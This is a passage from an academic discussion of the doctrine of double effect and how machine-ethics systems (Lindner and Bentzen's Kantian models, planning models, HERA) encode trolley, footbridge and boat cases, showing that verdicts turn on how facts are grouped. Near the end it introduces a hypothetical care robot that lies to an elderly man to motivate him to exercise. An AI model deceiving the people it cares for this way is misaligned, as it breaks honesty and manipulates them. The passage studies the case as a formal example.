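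One reply is to apply the doctrine only in advance, to the action as the agent plans it. Fischer and colleagues answer that people also use the doctrine to judge what an agent has actually done, and that Quinn's definition requires hindsight because it depends on whether what the agent intended contributed to the harm.

A better reply is to change the definition. Jeff McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* keeps Quinn's general idea but defines direct agency by the effects the agent intends, whether or not they come about. The agent must intend to affect or involve a person, and at least one strictly intended effect must be of the following kinds:

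- an effect that is itself bad for the person;
- an effect that the agent believes is bad for them under another description;
- an effect that he believes is sufficient, in the circumstances, for significant harm to them or a high probability of it.

The bomber who misses the school now counts as a direct agent, and so do we when Mary forgets her instructions. The pusher fits the last description because he believes that the collision will kill the man. This description again uses causal certainty, which was far too broad as a criterion of intention, but applies it only to what follows from an effect that the agent intends *on the victim*. The bystander intends no effect on the workman, so the certainty of the workman's death does not make him a direct agent.

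In a third library case, we carry the bomb away from the books and put it on the table where Mary is working. Quinn's and McMahan's accounts both count this as indirect agency, yet Fischer and colleagues find it as hard to justify as sending her to fetch the bomb. Their verdict is right, but other conditions of the doctrine explain it. Saving some books doesn't justify Mary's death, and we could have warned her or put the bomb somewhere else. If the bomb threatened five people and there were no other place to put it, the case would be close to the switch case.

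Fischer and colleagues' most troublesome example for Quinn varies a bomber case that Quinn credited to David Lewis. In the original case, as in Johnston's fortress, the sight of the explosions is enough to make the enemy leaders surrender. Quinn replied that this bomber does involve the civilians in something, because he means his bombs to explode over them. In the new version, an optical illusion during the plane's final approach convinces the leaders to surrender, and the approach irreversibly triggers the bombing. The explosions are now useless to the bomber, so it is hard to say what he intends for the civilians. If an illusion about them is enough to involve them, "involvement" means very little. McMahan's revision does not help either, since it still requires an intended effect on a person.

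### Consent and the soldier on the grenade

Quinn's definition also covers much innocent conduct. A commander who sends troops into a justified battle involves them in something useful and dangerous, and a court that summons a juror restricts her liberty. Quinn therefore confined his principle to acts that would infringe someone's rights whatever the agent intended. McMahan objects that this restriction excludes some of the worst cases. Suppose an heir sends his rich uncle into a storm to roll up the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him, and it does. The request violates no right, but the heir's intention is just what the doctrine should condemn. McMahan prefers to say that facts such as the victim's consent, guilt or duty to do what the agent intends for him cancel the usual objection to direct agency.

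Kershnar and Kelly, in *The Right-Based Criticism of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, draw a more sceptical conclusion from the role of rights. They argue that if an act violates a stringent right, the agent's intention can do little more than break a tie. In one of their cases, invading Nazis have strapped children to the front of their tanks, who will die wherever the defenders' shells strike. A gunner could improve his aim by using a child's head as the target. That would make the child useful to him, but Kershnar and Kelly do not think it makes firing any harder to justify.

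Quinn's rationale was roughly Kantian. People whom an agent can use only by limiting their rights should, in general, serve his goal "only voluntarily", and an agent who uses them anyway treats them as though they were there for his purposes. Fischer and colleagues reply that the victims of indirect agency have not consented either. They cite Shelly Kagan's remark that "the offensive attitude can be found on both sides of the line". *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Reibetanz 1998) adds that people can perform some of the acts the doctrine is supposed to permit for the same reasons that Quinn finds objectionable. The two trolley victims still differ, because the pusher benefits from the man's presence and the bystander does not benefit from the workman's. But lack of consent cannot fully explain why that difference matters.

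Kagan's other point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes up, is about a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. If somebody else shoved him onto it to protect the others, we would say they intended the harm to him as a means. The volunteer uses his own body in the same way, so it seems we should say that he also intends the harm to himself as a means. His death would then not be a mere side effect, and the doctrine could not distinguish his sacrifice from suicide in its usual way. The encyclopedia makes a similar argument about killing in self-defence with overwhelming force.

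Quinn and McMahan can both appeal to consent here, as Pruss does. That fits what most people would say about the two soldiers, but then consent, rather than the difference between means and side effect, explains why the sacrifice is permissible.

### Representing people in a program

A machine version of Quinn's principle would need a list of people, a record of what affects each of them, and a test of whether affecting them serves the agent's goal. Attaching a number to each fact is not enough, because a score of −1 for a death does not show who was harmed or whether anything else in the plan affected the same person. The program might not need a separate record of intention. Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, regards Quinn's condition as a promising answer to the closeness problem but argues that what matters is how an act's benefits actually depend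 on its effects on the victim. He thinks a moral theory centred on the agent's intentions is too concerned with the purity of the agent's own heart.

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) presents a system with all three parts, though its subject is Kant, not Quinn. Kant's second formulation tells people never to treat humanity, in themselves or in anyone else, merely as a means but always also as an end. The system adds a list of persons and an *affect relation* to HERA's causal agency models. Each entry in the relation links an action or consequence to a person, with a plus or minus sign. The modeller writes these entries, the structural equations and the goals of each action by hand.

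The definitions use the but-for test for causes, and an action counts as a cause of itself:

- An action treats a person as an **end** if at least one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively.
- On **Reading 1**, it treats a person as a **means** if it causes something that affects them, for better or worse, and that thing in turn causes one of the goals.
- On **Reading 2**, it treats a person as a **means** if it causes anything that affects them.

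An action is permissible if, whenever it treats someone as a means, it also treats that person as an end. In Lindner and Bentzen's model of the switch case, the workman's death again does not cause anyone's survival, so Reading 1 permits pulling the lever. Reading 2 forbids it, because the death affects the workman and none of the goals benefits him. They think Reading 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of using someone, but leave the choice to the modeller.

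Some of their other results show how much this principle differs from Quinn's. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Nobody is harmed, but the action is impermissible because Alice's happiness is a means and not one of Bob's goals. If the modeller adds it to the goals, the action becomes permissible. The principle also permits Bob to have his leg amputated to save his life, because he benefits from the goal, although a strict doctrine of double effect would forbid the harmful means. It forbids both suicide to escape pain and borrowing money on a false promise. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that they cannot handle Kant's example of a man who neglects his talents.

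They do not encode the footbridge case, but their definitions apply to it easily. Let the push cause a collision, *hit*, which causes both the man's death and the survival of the five:

*hit := push*

*dead := hit*

*survive1 := hit*, and so on up to *survive5 := hit*

The verdict then depends on the affect relation. Only the first row of the table uses a published model, and the other rows apply the same definitions to altered or new encodings.

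| Case | What affects the one person | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | His death (−) | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Switch | His death (−) and the pulling of the lever (−) | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Footbridge | His death (−) | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Footbridge | His death (−) and the collision (−) | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Footbridge | His death (−), the collision (−) and the rescue of the five (+) | Permissible | Permissible |

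Reading 1 gives the usual pair of verdicts only if the modeller records that the collision affects the man on the bridge and that pulling the lever does not affect the workman. The first entry is easy to defend, because being hit by a trolley is bad for anyone. Quinn would defend the second by saying that the bystander does not involve the workman in anything. But the formal definitions contain no such test, and Lindner and Bentzen's own examples do not follow a single rule. In the false-promise model, the act of borrowing affects Alice directly, whereas in the switch model only surviving or dying affects a person. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which formalises a different formulation of Kant's principle, criticises the earlier work for relying on "an informal and subjective notion of affect".

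The suicide model depends just as much on this relation. It has no entry for how death affects Bob, on the grounds that someone who no longer exists cannot benefit. A modeller who thought release from pain was good for Bob could add one positive entry for death, and the suicide would become permissible on both readings.

The wording of a structural equation can matter too. In another of Lindner and Bentzen's models, Alice is drowning and Bob can *rescue* her or *refrain*. Under the equation, she drowns if there has been an accident and Bob does not rescue her. Refraining is permissible on both readings, so they add a further principle that favours actions whose goals benefit the most people. Suppose the equation instead used "Bob refrains" in place of "Bob does not rescue her". Bob always does exactly one of the two, so both equations describe the same outcomes. With the new wording, however,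 the but-for test counts his refraining as a cause of her drowning, and Reading 2 forbids it without any further principle.

The last row of the table shows a problem that better entries would not fix. Suppose the man on the bridge would be glad to see the five survive, perhaps because one of them is his daughter. The goal then affects him positively, so the definitions treat him as an end and permit the push, even if he begs the pusher not to do it. Likewise, if the soldier in the grenade case cares about his comrades, the definitions permit him to throw himself on the grenade, but they also permit anyone else to shove him onto it. A program that followed Quinn would have to record whether each person had agreed to take part, which these models do not represent.

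## Choosing the facts: planning models of the footbridge

Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian models need a hand-written entry for every event that affects a person. Planning models have no such entries, and *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner and colleagues, describes a case only by its facts, actions, goals and moral value labels. The means test determines from these whether the agent uses someone's death, so its result depends on which facts the modeller includes.

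These are their two trolley encodings. The sign *:=* gives a variable a new value.

| Part | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | *man*: alive, dead; *men*: alive, dead; *tram*: start, left, right; *lever*: left, right | *man*: onBridge, deadOnTrack; *men*: alive, dead |
| Initial state | *man = alive*, *men = alive*, *tram = start*, *lever = right* | *man = onBridge*, *men = alive* |
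| Goal | *men = alive* | *men = alive* |
| Agent's action | *pull*: moves the lever to its other position | *push*: if *man = onBridge*, then *man := deadOnTrack* |
| Timed event *advance* | At times 1 and 2: a tram at *start* goes to the track the lever selects; if *tram = right*, then *men := dead*; if *tram = left*, then *man := dead* | At time 1: if *man = onBridge*, then *men := dead* |
| Labels on actions | *pull* 0 | *push* −1 |
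| Labels on facts | *man*: alive 1, dead −1; *men*: alive 5, dead −5; *tram* and *lever* 0 | *man*: onBridge 1, deadOnTrack −1; *men*: alive 5, dead −5 |

The variable *men* stands for all five people on the main track. The footbridge model is much less detailed than the other model, with no variable for the trolley, the track or the collision. The trolley appears only as the event *advance*, which kills the five if the man is still on the bridge when it happens. The man can only be on the bridge or dead on the track. The label of 1 for *onBridge* makes sense only because *onBridge* also means that he is alive.

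### Deleting an effect

By Definition 5 in the paper, a fact is a means to a goal if the goal holds at the end of the plan but would fail if one deleted that fact from the effects of some set of actions. Lindner and colleagues designed this test to replace an earlier one by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, which goes by the order of actions and their preconditions. Definition 6 forbids a plan if any morally bad fact that holds at the end is a means to a goal. Definition 7, the full principle of double effect, has five conditions:

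1. No action in the plan has a label below zero.
2. At least one goal fact has a label above zero.
3. No goal fact has a label below zero.
4. The plan satisfies Definition 6.
5. The labels of all the facts in the final state add up to more than zero.

The second and third conditions stand in for right intention, but they cover only the goal. Only the fourth condition covers whether the agent uses a harm as a means to that goal.

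To test a fact, the planner reruns the plan without that effect. The affected variable keeps its old value, and the planner skips any later action that has become impossible and continues with the rest. The agent never reacts to the change, so the test does not represent someone like Foot's judge, who would find another way to kill the innocent man if the hanging failed.

In the switch case, the tram takes the left track at time 1 and kills the man at time 2. His death is the only bad fact at the end. Without it, the tram would still be on the left track and the five would still be alive, so the death is not a means, and the plan satisfies all five conditions.

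In the footbridge case, the only bad fact at the end is *man = deadOnTrack*, which is an effect of *push*. If that effect is deleted, *push* does nothing. The man stays on the bridge, *advance* kills the five and the goal fails, so the death counts as a means. Lindner and colleagues report this as one of two reasons against pushing. The other is that *push* is labelled as bad in itself, which breaks the first condition.

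The second reason goes further than the model supports. The deletion removes the man's whole fall, and the encoding has no state in which he lands on the track and survives. Someone who thinks the pusher needs the man's body on the track but not his death could accept every step of the calculation and still deny that the death is a means.

The switch case also raises a small question about whether the definition covers the effects of events. The workman's death is an effect of *advance*, which is a timed event and not something the bystander does. The 2019 definition mentions only actions in the plan, and a plan in this system is a list of the agent's own actions. In the 2018 workshop version, however, Lindner and colleagues say that the deleted effect may belong either to the agent's actions or to events. This must be the right reading, because otherwise a terror bomber could avoid violating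 the means condition by using a time bomb. The deaths would be effects of the explosion, so the test could not delete them.

### Separating the man's place from his life

The paper does not contain a split encoding of the footbridge, but its definitions apply to one without any change. Replace the variable *man* with two variables, *place* (bridge or track) and *life* (alive or dead). He starts on the bridge and alive, and the action and the event become:

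*push*: if *place = bridge*, then *place := track* and *life := dead*

*advance*, at time 1: if *place = bridge*, then *men := dead*

The goal is the same as before. Being dead scores −1, being alive scores 1, and being in either place scores 0, so the only bad fact at the end is *life = dead*. Without that effect, the push still puts the man on the track, *advance* does not kill the five, and the goal holds. His death is no longer a means, so the plan passes the fourth condition. The result is the same if the modeller has the trolley, rather than the push, kill the man.

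The label on *push* is a separate choice, which gives four combinations. The goal is good and the final state adds up to 5 − 1 = 4 in all of them, so only the first and fourth conditions can change the verdict. The top row is the published model, and the other three rows are new.

| Encoding of the man | Label on *push* | Nature of the act | Means condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused (*deadOnTrack*) | −1 | Fails | Fails | Impermissible |
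| Fused (*deadOnTrack*) | 0 | Passes | Fails | Impermissible |
| Split (*place* and *life*) | −1 | Fails | Passes | Impermissible |
| Split (*place* and *life*) | 0 | Passes | Passes | Permissible |

Only the split encoding with a label of 0 permits the push. With a label of −1, the push is forbidden under either encoding, but the verdict then comes from the label alone and the planner adds nothing. The two rows with 0 are a natural way to encode Thomson's handrail case, since wobbling a handrail is not wrong in itself. In that case, the verdict depends entirely on whether the modeller has recorded the man's place and his death as one fact or two.

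The original variable can include the missing state if it has three values, *onBridge*, *aliveOnTrack* and *deadOnTrack*. The third value helps only if *push* sets the man to *aliveOnTrack* and *advance* then changes *aliveOnTrack* to *deadOnTrack*. Deleting the death then leaves him alive on the track, and the push passes the means condition. If *push* still sets him directly to *deadOnTrack*, deleting that effect puts him back on the bridge, and the five die as before. The two versions have the same variables, goal and final state, and differ only in whether the man dies in one step or two.

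### An impossible survivor

A defender of the published model could object that the split encoding depends on a physically impossible case. Nobody stops a trolley with his body and survives, so there may seem to be no point in asking what would happen if someone did.

However, the published switch model depends on the same kind of miracle. When the planner deletes the workman's death, the tram has reached him on his track and he is still alive. Lindner and colleagues rely on this impossible state to show that his death is not a means, so they could not reject the corresponding state on the footbridge merely because it is impossible.

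In another example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent's action makes a neutral fact *p* and a harmful fact *h* true. A later event achieves the goal if *p* and *h* are both true or both false when it occurs, and it makes *h* true in any case. Deleting only *h* from the action's effects leaves *p* true and *h* false before the event, so the goal fails and the harm counts as a means. Yet if the agent had done nothing, both facts would have been false before the event, which would still have achieved the goal and caused the harm. Lindner and colleagues use this example to show that a plan can violate Definition 6 even though leaving out its actions would not have prevented the harm. The example also shows that their test removes *h* while keeping *p*, even though the agent may have no way to bring about *p* without *h*.

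The published switch model uses separate variables for where the trolley is and whether the workman is alive, while the published footbridge model uses a single variable for both where the man is and whether he is alive. The paper gives no reason for the difference. Each choice may simply have been the shortest way to write that story down.

### Joining the trolley's place to the workman's death

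The same choice can be made in the other direction. The following encoding of the switch case is not in the paper either. It gives the trolley two values, *onMain*, which means that it is heading for the five and the workman is alive, and *onSideManDead*, which means that it is on the side track and he is dead:

*pull*: if *tram = onMain*, then *tram := onSideManDead*

*advance*, at time 1: if *tram = onMain*, then *men := dead*

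The initial state is *tram = onMain* and *men = alive*, and the goal is *men = alive*. The labels are 1 for *onMain*, −1 for *onSideManDead*, 0 for *pull* and, as usual, 5 if the five men live and −5 if they die. After the bystander pulls the lever, the only bad fact is *tram = onSideManDead*. If that effect is deleted, the trolley stays on the main track and kills the five, so the workman's death now counts as a means and the bystander may not pull the lever.

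This encoding has the same form as the published footbridge model. Renaming *tram* to *man*, *onMain* to *onBridge*, *onSideManDead* to *deadOnTrack* and *pull* to *push* makes the two identical except for the label on the action. No refinement of the means test could therefore distinguish them if the program uses only the variables, rules and labels. Its designers would have to make it reject one of the encodings or give it more information about what the names refer to.

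Few modellers would write the switch case like this, because a trolley's position and a workman's life belong to different objects and it seems perverse to put them in one variable. But a man's position and his life are also different properties, even though they belong to the same man. On Kim's account of events, that is enough to make his arrival on the track and his death two events.

Merging the facts does not always rule out pulling the lever, because the verdict also depends on the state that remains after the merged fact is deleted. Suppose the modeller keeps the published variables *lever* and *tram* and merges only *tram = left* with the workman's death. When the planner deletes the merged fact, the tram stays at *start*. Under the published rules, the five die only if *tram = right*, so a tram that stays at *start* hits nobody. The goal still holds, and pulling the lever passes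 the test.

### Choosing the grain on principle

A modeller could use Fitzpatrick's constitution criterion to decide when to fuse facts, recording an intended means and a harm as one fact if the means constitutes the harm, and as two if it merely causes it. The trolley's position and the workman's death would then be separate facts. But on the footbridge, being on the track does not constitute being dead. If anything constitutes the man's death, it is the crushing of his body, so the fused fact should be something like *body = crushedAndDead*, with his location in a separate variable.

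The verdict still depends on how the modeller writes the rule for when the five die. If they die whenever the man is on the bridge, deleting the crushing leaves him on the track and they survive, so the push passes the means condition. If they die unless a body has stopped the trolley, and *crushedAndDead* is the only fact that records this, they die when it is deleted, so the push fails. The second rule is closer to the physics, but both give the same outcome for every action the agent can take. A modeller who accepts Fitzpatrick's criterion must also decide which fact the rescue depends on.

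Another approach keeps the facts separate but changes their labels. In the split encoding, *place = track* is a means to saving the five, because deleting it leaves the man on the bridge. The push passes the means condition only because this fact is labelled 0. If the modeller thinks that lying in front of a trolley is a grave danger and labels it −1, the push fails the condition again, even though its total is still positive (5 − 1 − 1 = 3). This is close to Pruss's explanation of why the push is wrong, and it partly resembles Quinn's idea that the pusher involves the man in a harmful collision.

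But the workman is in danger too, so a sceptic could put −1 on *tram = left*. In the published switch model, this would not change the verdict because, oddly, diverting the tram does not count as a means to saving the five. Deleting *tram = left* again leaves the tram stuck at *start*, where it is harmless. If the modeller more realistically had an undiverted tram run on towards the five, *tram = left* would be a means and the new label would make pulling the lever impermissible. To avoid this, the modeller needs a reason to label the man's position as bad and the tram's as neutral. Pruss's answer, that only the collision is dangerous in itself, is reasonable, but the modeller has to apply it before running the planner.

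The published footbridge model represents the body on the track and the death as a single fact, so even a logic of intention that draws finer distinctions, such as the one in *Hyperintensional Intention*, could not separate them.

### Harms that end before the plan does

Definition 6 covers only bad facts that hold in the final state. Death is permanent, so this does not matter on the footbridge, but it matters for temporary harms such as pain. Suppose an interrogator hurts a prisoner until he reveals a code, and the pain then stops. The pain is a means to getting the code, but *pain = yes* is false by the end of the plan, so the means test does not cover it.

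Lindner and colleagues know that their do-no-harm principle, which also looks only at the final state, allows an agent to cause harm that later heals. They suggest that a modeller who dislikes this can add facts that become true when a harm happens and stay true forever. As it stands, this remedy does not work for the means condition. Suppose the interrogation makes both *pain* and *hasBeenHurt* true, and the prisoner reveals the code if he is in pain. At the end, *hasBeenHurt* is the only bad fact. If the planner deletes it, the pain still occurs and the prisoner still talks, so *hasBeenHurt* is not a means and the interrogation passes. The permanent record of the harm is a separate fact from the pain that makes the prisoner talk, much as the man's death is separate from the position of his body in the split encoding.

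### Why the planner checks subsets of effects

In the trolley models, each harm comes about only once, so the planner has only one deletion to try. Longer plans can produce the same fact several times. In the room lit by both a lamp and a candle, for example, the planner has to remove the light from both to show that light is a means to seeing.

A rule that always deleted every occurrence would go wrong in other plans. Their example is a switch that toggles a light and springs back, in a plan that presses it twice. Deleting both presses leaves the light in the same final state as the original plan, but deleting just one does not. Lindner and colleagues therefore count a fact as a means if *any* subset of its occurrences makes the difference. (This has a strange side. If the light was off at first and the goal is to have it off, the pressing counts as a means to that goal, although the light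 would have been off if nobody had touched the switch.)

If *n* actions produce the same fact, there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to delete it from one or more of them, which is more than a million when *n* is 20. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan against the principle of double effect is co-NP-complete. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. Here the proof is a harmful fact and a list of actions to delete it from, and rerunning the plan without those effects confirms that the goal fails. A "yes" answer may require ruling out every such list. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method that worked for all plans would show that P = NP.

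The hardness proof translates logical formulas into plans. Each choice of effects to delete corresponds to an assignment of truth values to the formula's variables, so finding a deletion that matters is as hard as finding an assignment that makes the formula true. Only the fourth condition causes this difficulty, since a computer can check the other four quickly. Utilitarianism is at least as hard to check in this framework, and probably harder. Checking it is PSPACE-complete, because the planner has to establish that no reachable state is better than the plan's final state.

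These results concern how long it takes to reach a verdict on a given encoding. If *push* is labelled 0, even an infinitely fast planner would classify the push as forbidden in the fused encoding and permitted in the split one. It also could not determine which encoding better describes a man falling in front of a trolley.

### Ethical planning without a means test

Other work on ethical planning has studied simpler principles, or how to explain a plan's ethics to users. In *Moral Planning*, a student project that Lindner and Mattmüller supervised, Benninger (2018) looked for ways to generate plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) builds on an existing ethical framework so that users can make suggestions about a robot's plan and receive contrastive explanations, which explain one plan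 by comparing it with another.

The means condition itself appears in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), which uses structural equations instead of a planner. In its example, people can leave a dangerous house only if they can see, and they can see if the lights are on or there is daylight. Having the lights on scores −1 and the people's safety scores 10. One of the rules is that no negative consequence may be the causal means of a positive one. If there is no daylight and a but-for test decides what counts as a cause, that rule, applied literally, would forbid turning on the lights to let people escape. The rule ignores the size of the harm, so a modeller who labels a trivial drawback as negative may make a sensible rescue break the rule.

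*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a more recent prototype in which a user supplies a planning problem and some general principles, such as beneficence or privacy. A language model drafts specific rules, and the user edits them and rates the importance of their ethical features from 1 to 5. The software then turns the rules into action costs for an ordinary planner. Killing someone can have a high cost, but that cost does not by itself depend on whether the rest of the plan needs the death. To reproduce the means condition, somebody would have to decide in advance which actions use a harm as a means and set their costs accordingly. The user also supplies the file that defines the facts, so the grain of the description is chosen before any ethical rules are drafted.

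Planning researchers rarely question that choice, according to the survey *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026). The survey covers work that alters a planning problem to see what would change, and sorts it by whether it alters the available facts, the actions, the initial state or the goal. Lindner and colleagues' test alters the actions, since it deletes their effects, while splitting *deadOnTrack* alters the set of facts. The notable exception the survey gives to treating that set as fixed is a system that can create and remove objects during a plan, such as an extra delivery truck. This adds facts about new objects but does not divide an existing fact in two.

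Modellers might have to think harder about grain when outcomes are uncertain. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) object that Lindner and colleagues' approach assumes that every action has a fixed result. Their system attaches probabilities to outcomes. In their main example, Hal has lost his insulin and can either wait for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each of two hours. If he takes the insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies and 0.1 that both die. The system compares outcomes under several moral theories and selects the choice least likely to look wrong in hindsight when a better one was available.

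If the man had even a small chance of surviving, a footbridge model of this kind would have to include a state in which he is on the track and alive. The modeller could then no longer treat *deadOnTrack* as the only alternative to *onBridge*. But the judgments in Kolker and colleagues' system apply to single steps between states, whereas Definition 5 requires rerunning a whole plan with an effect removed. Their system could assign a value to the man's death on the track, but it has no test for whether the rescue depended on that death.

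## Switching a consequence off: structural equations and the boat dilemma

Before the planner, Lindner and Nebel worked with the philosopher Martin Mose Bentzen on a simpler system called HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library for robots. HERA evaluates one action at a time, so it has no plan to rerun. It describes a case with structural equations. To test whether a harm is a means to a benefit, it switches the harm off and recalculates whether the benefit still follows.

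The treatment of double effect came from Bentzen's *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016), which took a robot dilemma studied by Alan Winfield and reduced the question of whether an action is permissible to whether a formula is true. His *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016) represents actions with a logic of agency, their effects with Judea Pearl's causal graphs, and an agent's intentions as a set of consequences. Bentzen thought double effect was suitable mainly for disasters and war. For most civilian robots he preferred a stricter rule, under which a robot should make things better for most people without making them worse for anyone. Philosophers have since taken up similar models. Rothfus's *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning* (2025) represents consequentialist and double-effect theories as using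 the same decision rule with different inputs.

### The five clauses

A causal agency model has true-or-false variables for actions and consequences. Exactly one action is true in each option. An equation determines the value of each consequence, and the modeller writes a set of intentions for each action by hand. Actions and consequences also have moral value labels, which HERA calls utilities. The switch model of Lindner and colleagues has one equation for the workman's death and another for the deaths of the five.

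HERA identifies causes with a but-for test, intervening on one variable at a time. An action is permissible under double effect if it satisfies five clauses:

1. The action's own label is not below zero.
2. Nothing the agent intends has a label below zero.
3. The agent intends at least one consequence with a label above zero.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The labels of the consequences add up to more than zero.

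"Consequences" here means only outcomes for which the action is a but-for cause, including things that don't happen, such as the five not dying. The later planner adds up the labels of everything that holds at the end, whereas HERA adds up only the labels of what the agent brought about. In the switch case both sums are 4, and both systems permit the action.

### The man who would drown anyway

In the boat dilemma, an overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he will die, but the boat will float and the other three passengers will live. With words in place of the numbered variables, ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the published equations are:

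*sinks := ¬throw*

*manDies := throw ∨ sinks*

*threeDie := sinks*

The man's death scores −1 and his survival scores 1. The deaths of the other three together score −3, and their survival scores 3. The sinking has no label of its own, so it counts as 0. When the crew throw the man, they intend the throwing and the survival of the other three.

HERA permits throwing the man overboard. Lindner and colleagues admit that this seems to contradict the means clause, but reply that the throwing is not a but-for cause of his death, because without it the boat would sink and he would drown with everyone else. His death is therefore not a consequence of the action in HERA's sense. Clause 4 does not apply to it, and it is left out of the sum in clause 5, which comes to 3.

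That is what the definitions imply, but it is a strange account of how the man dies. The same reasoning would clear a murderer whose victim was about to die of something else. Lindner and colleagues mention that Joseph Halpern has more elaborate definitions of causation, but set them aside as irrelevant to their purposes. One of them is relevant to the boat, because it allows us to hold other variables at their actual values while we remove the suspected cause. The boat actually stays afloat, so we hold it afloat and remove the throwing, and the man lives. On that definition, throwing him overboard causes his death.

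The verdict doesn't depend on this dispute, however. Suppose HERA did examine the man's death. We can test whether the death is a means by using the 2017 paper's kind of intervention, although this test is not in the paper. We switch off *manDies* and nothing else. The man is still in the sea, though now alive, and the boat is still light enough to float. The three survive, so his death is not a but-for cause of their survival, and clause 4 is satisfied. Switching off *manDies* can't change anything else in the model because no other equation contains it, and any variable like this will satisfy clause 4, whatever its label.

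We can check this by giving the man a chance of survival. Suppose the boat carries a one-man raft, which he would take if the boat sank but cannot reach if the crew throw him into the sea. This is a new version of the case, and only one equation changes:

*manDies := throw*

The man would now live if the crew did not throw him, so throwing him is a but-for cause of his death, and HERA must evaluate the death. The means clause is still satisfied, for the same reason as before. The sum falls from 3 to 2 but stays above zero, so HERA permits the crew to throw him.

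The altered boat case also has the same form as the switch case. In both, acting kills one person and not acting kills the others, though the boat case has the sinking as an extra step. HERA therefore can't distinguish the man thrown overboard from the workman on the side track, even though the crew physically handle the man and the bystander never touches the workman.

People may well care whether the victim is doomed. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (2017), Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues showed 60 participants pairs of dilemmas and asked which decision was harder. Between the trolley and the boat, 44 chose the trolley and 16 the boat. The researchers had predicted this from the equations, because in the boat case everyone who dies if the crew act would also die if they did nothing. But the boat was the only case of that type they tested, and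 they asked which decision was harder for a participant aiming to save lives, not whether throwing the man overboard was permissible.

The verdict of HERA's Pareto principle does depend on the man's prospects. The principle forbids an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. In the published boat model, it forbids doing nothing, since throwing the man overboard makes nobody worse off. With the raft added, it permits either choice. Double effect permits throwing him overboard in both versions.

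### The footbridge with one variable or two

The boat case differs slightly from the footbridge case because the crew only need the man to be gone, while the pusher needs his body on the track. Lindner and colleagues' paper on HERA does not model the footbridge, so the two models below are new, but they use the paper's definitions unchanged. In both, pushing has a label of 0 so that clause 1 cannot decide the case, and the pusher intends the push and the survival of the five.

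One version records the blocking of the trolley and the man's death separately:

*blocks := push*

*manDies := blocks*

*fiveDie := ¬blocks*

Blocking the trolley scores 0 and the man's death scores −1. If we switch off the death, his body still blocks the trolley and the five still live, so the push satisfies clause 4. Saving the five scores 5, which makes the total 5 − 1 = 4, and HERA permits the push.

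The other version has a single variable, with a label of −1, for his blocking the trolley and dying:

*blocksAndDies := push*

*fiveDie := ¬blocksAndDies*

If we switch this fact off, the five die, so it is a but-for cause of their survival. Because the fact is also bad, clause 4 fails and HERA forbids the push. The other four clauses give the same results as before.

| Model | Fact labelled bad | If we switch it off | Means clause | Sum | Verdict |
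|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, as published | His death | The three still live | Passes | 3 | Permissible |
| Boat with a raft (new) | His death | The three still live | Passes | 2 | Permissible |
| Footbridge, two variables (new) | His death | The five still live | Passes | 4 | Permissible |
| Footbridge, one variable (new) | His blocking the trolley and dying | The five die | Fails | 4 | Impermissible |

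The single variable works like *deadOnTrack* in the planning model, but because it can only be true or false, its equations are easier to question. "He blocks the trolley and dies" is false if he stays on the bridge and also if he blocks the trolley and survives. The equation for *fiveDie* treats these two cases alike, so it implies that the five would die even if he stopped the trolley and survived. Replying that he could not survive is no better a defence here than it was for the planner, since HERA's switch model also relies on an impossible survivor.

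Using two variables is not enough to make HERA permit the push. A modeller could keep *blocks* and *manDies* separate and write *fiveDie := ¬manDies*. Each action would have the same outcome as before, but the death would now count as a means and HERA would forbid the push. This equation is false, however, because it implies that the five would die if the man's body stopped the trolley but he survived.

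In the lecture slides *Formal Ethics for Social Robots*, Bentzen (2017) describes a case very like the footbridge. A hacked self-driving vehicle threatens four people, and an agent can push a small car into its path. The car is smashed and one person dies, but the vehicle stops and the four survive. A single variable, *car_smashed*, stands for the wreck, and the diagram puts the person's death in the same box. The vehicle stops only if *car_smashed* is true. The slides give no labels and no verdict, but we can derive a verdict from the definitions once we add labels. If *car_smashed* scores −1, HERA forbids the push. If it scores 0 and the death has its own variable that depends on *car_smashed*, HERA permits the push, provided the four lives outweigh the one.

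A modeller could forbid the push in every version by labelling the action −1, which violates clause 1. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney consider giving this label to pulling the lever in a trolley case. They think the label is justified if the modeller believes that pulling the lever and causing the death are the same thing, and they conclude that a moral judgment depends on how someone conceives of the situation as well as on principles. This is a fair point, but anyone who forbids the push because pushing the man is killing him should also forbid the bystander to pull the lever. Bennett made this objection to the identity view.

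### The lie and the burning house

HERA's means clause does forbid one of the three actions in the 2017 paper. A care robot wants the elderly Mr Smith to exercise, so it tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is untrue, but it works:

*falseBelief := lie*

*motivated := falseBelief*

*exercises := motivated*

*healthy := exercises*

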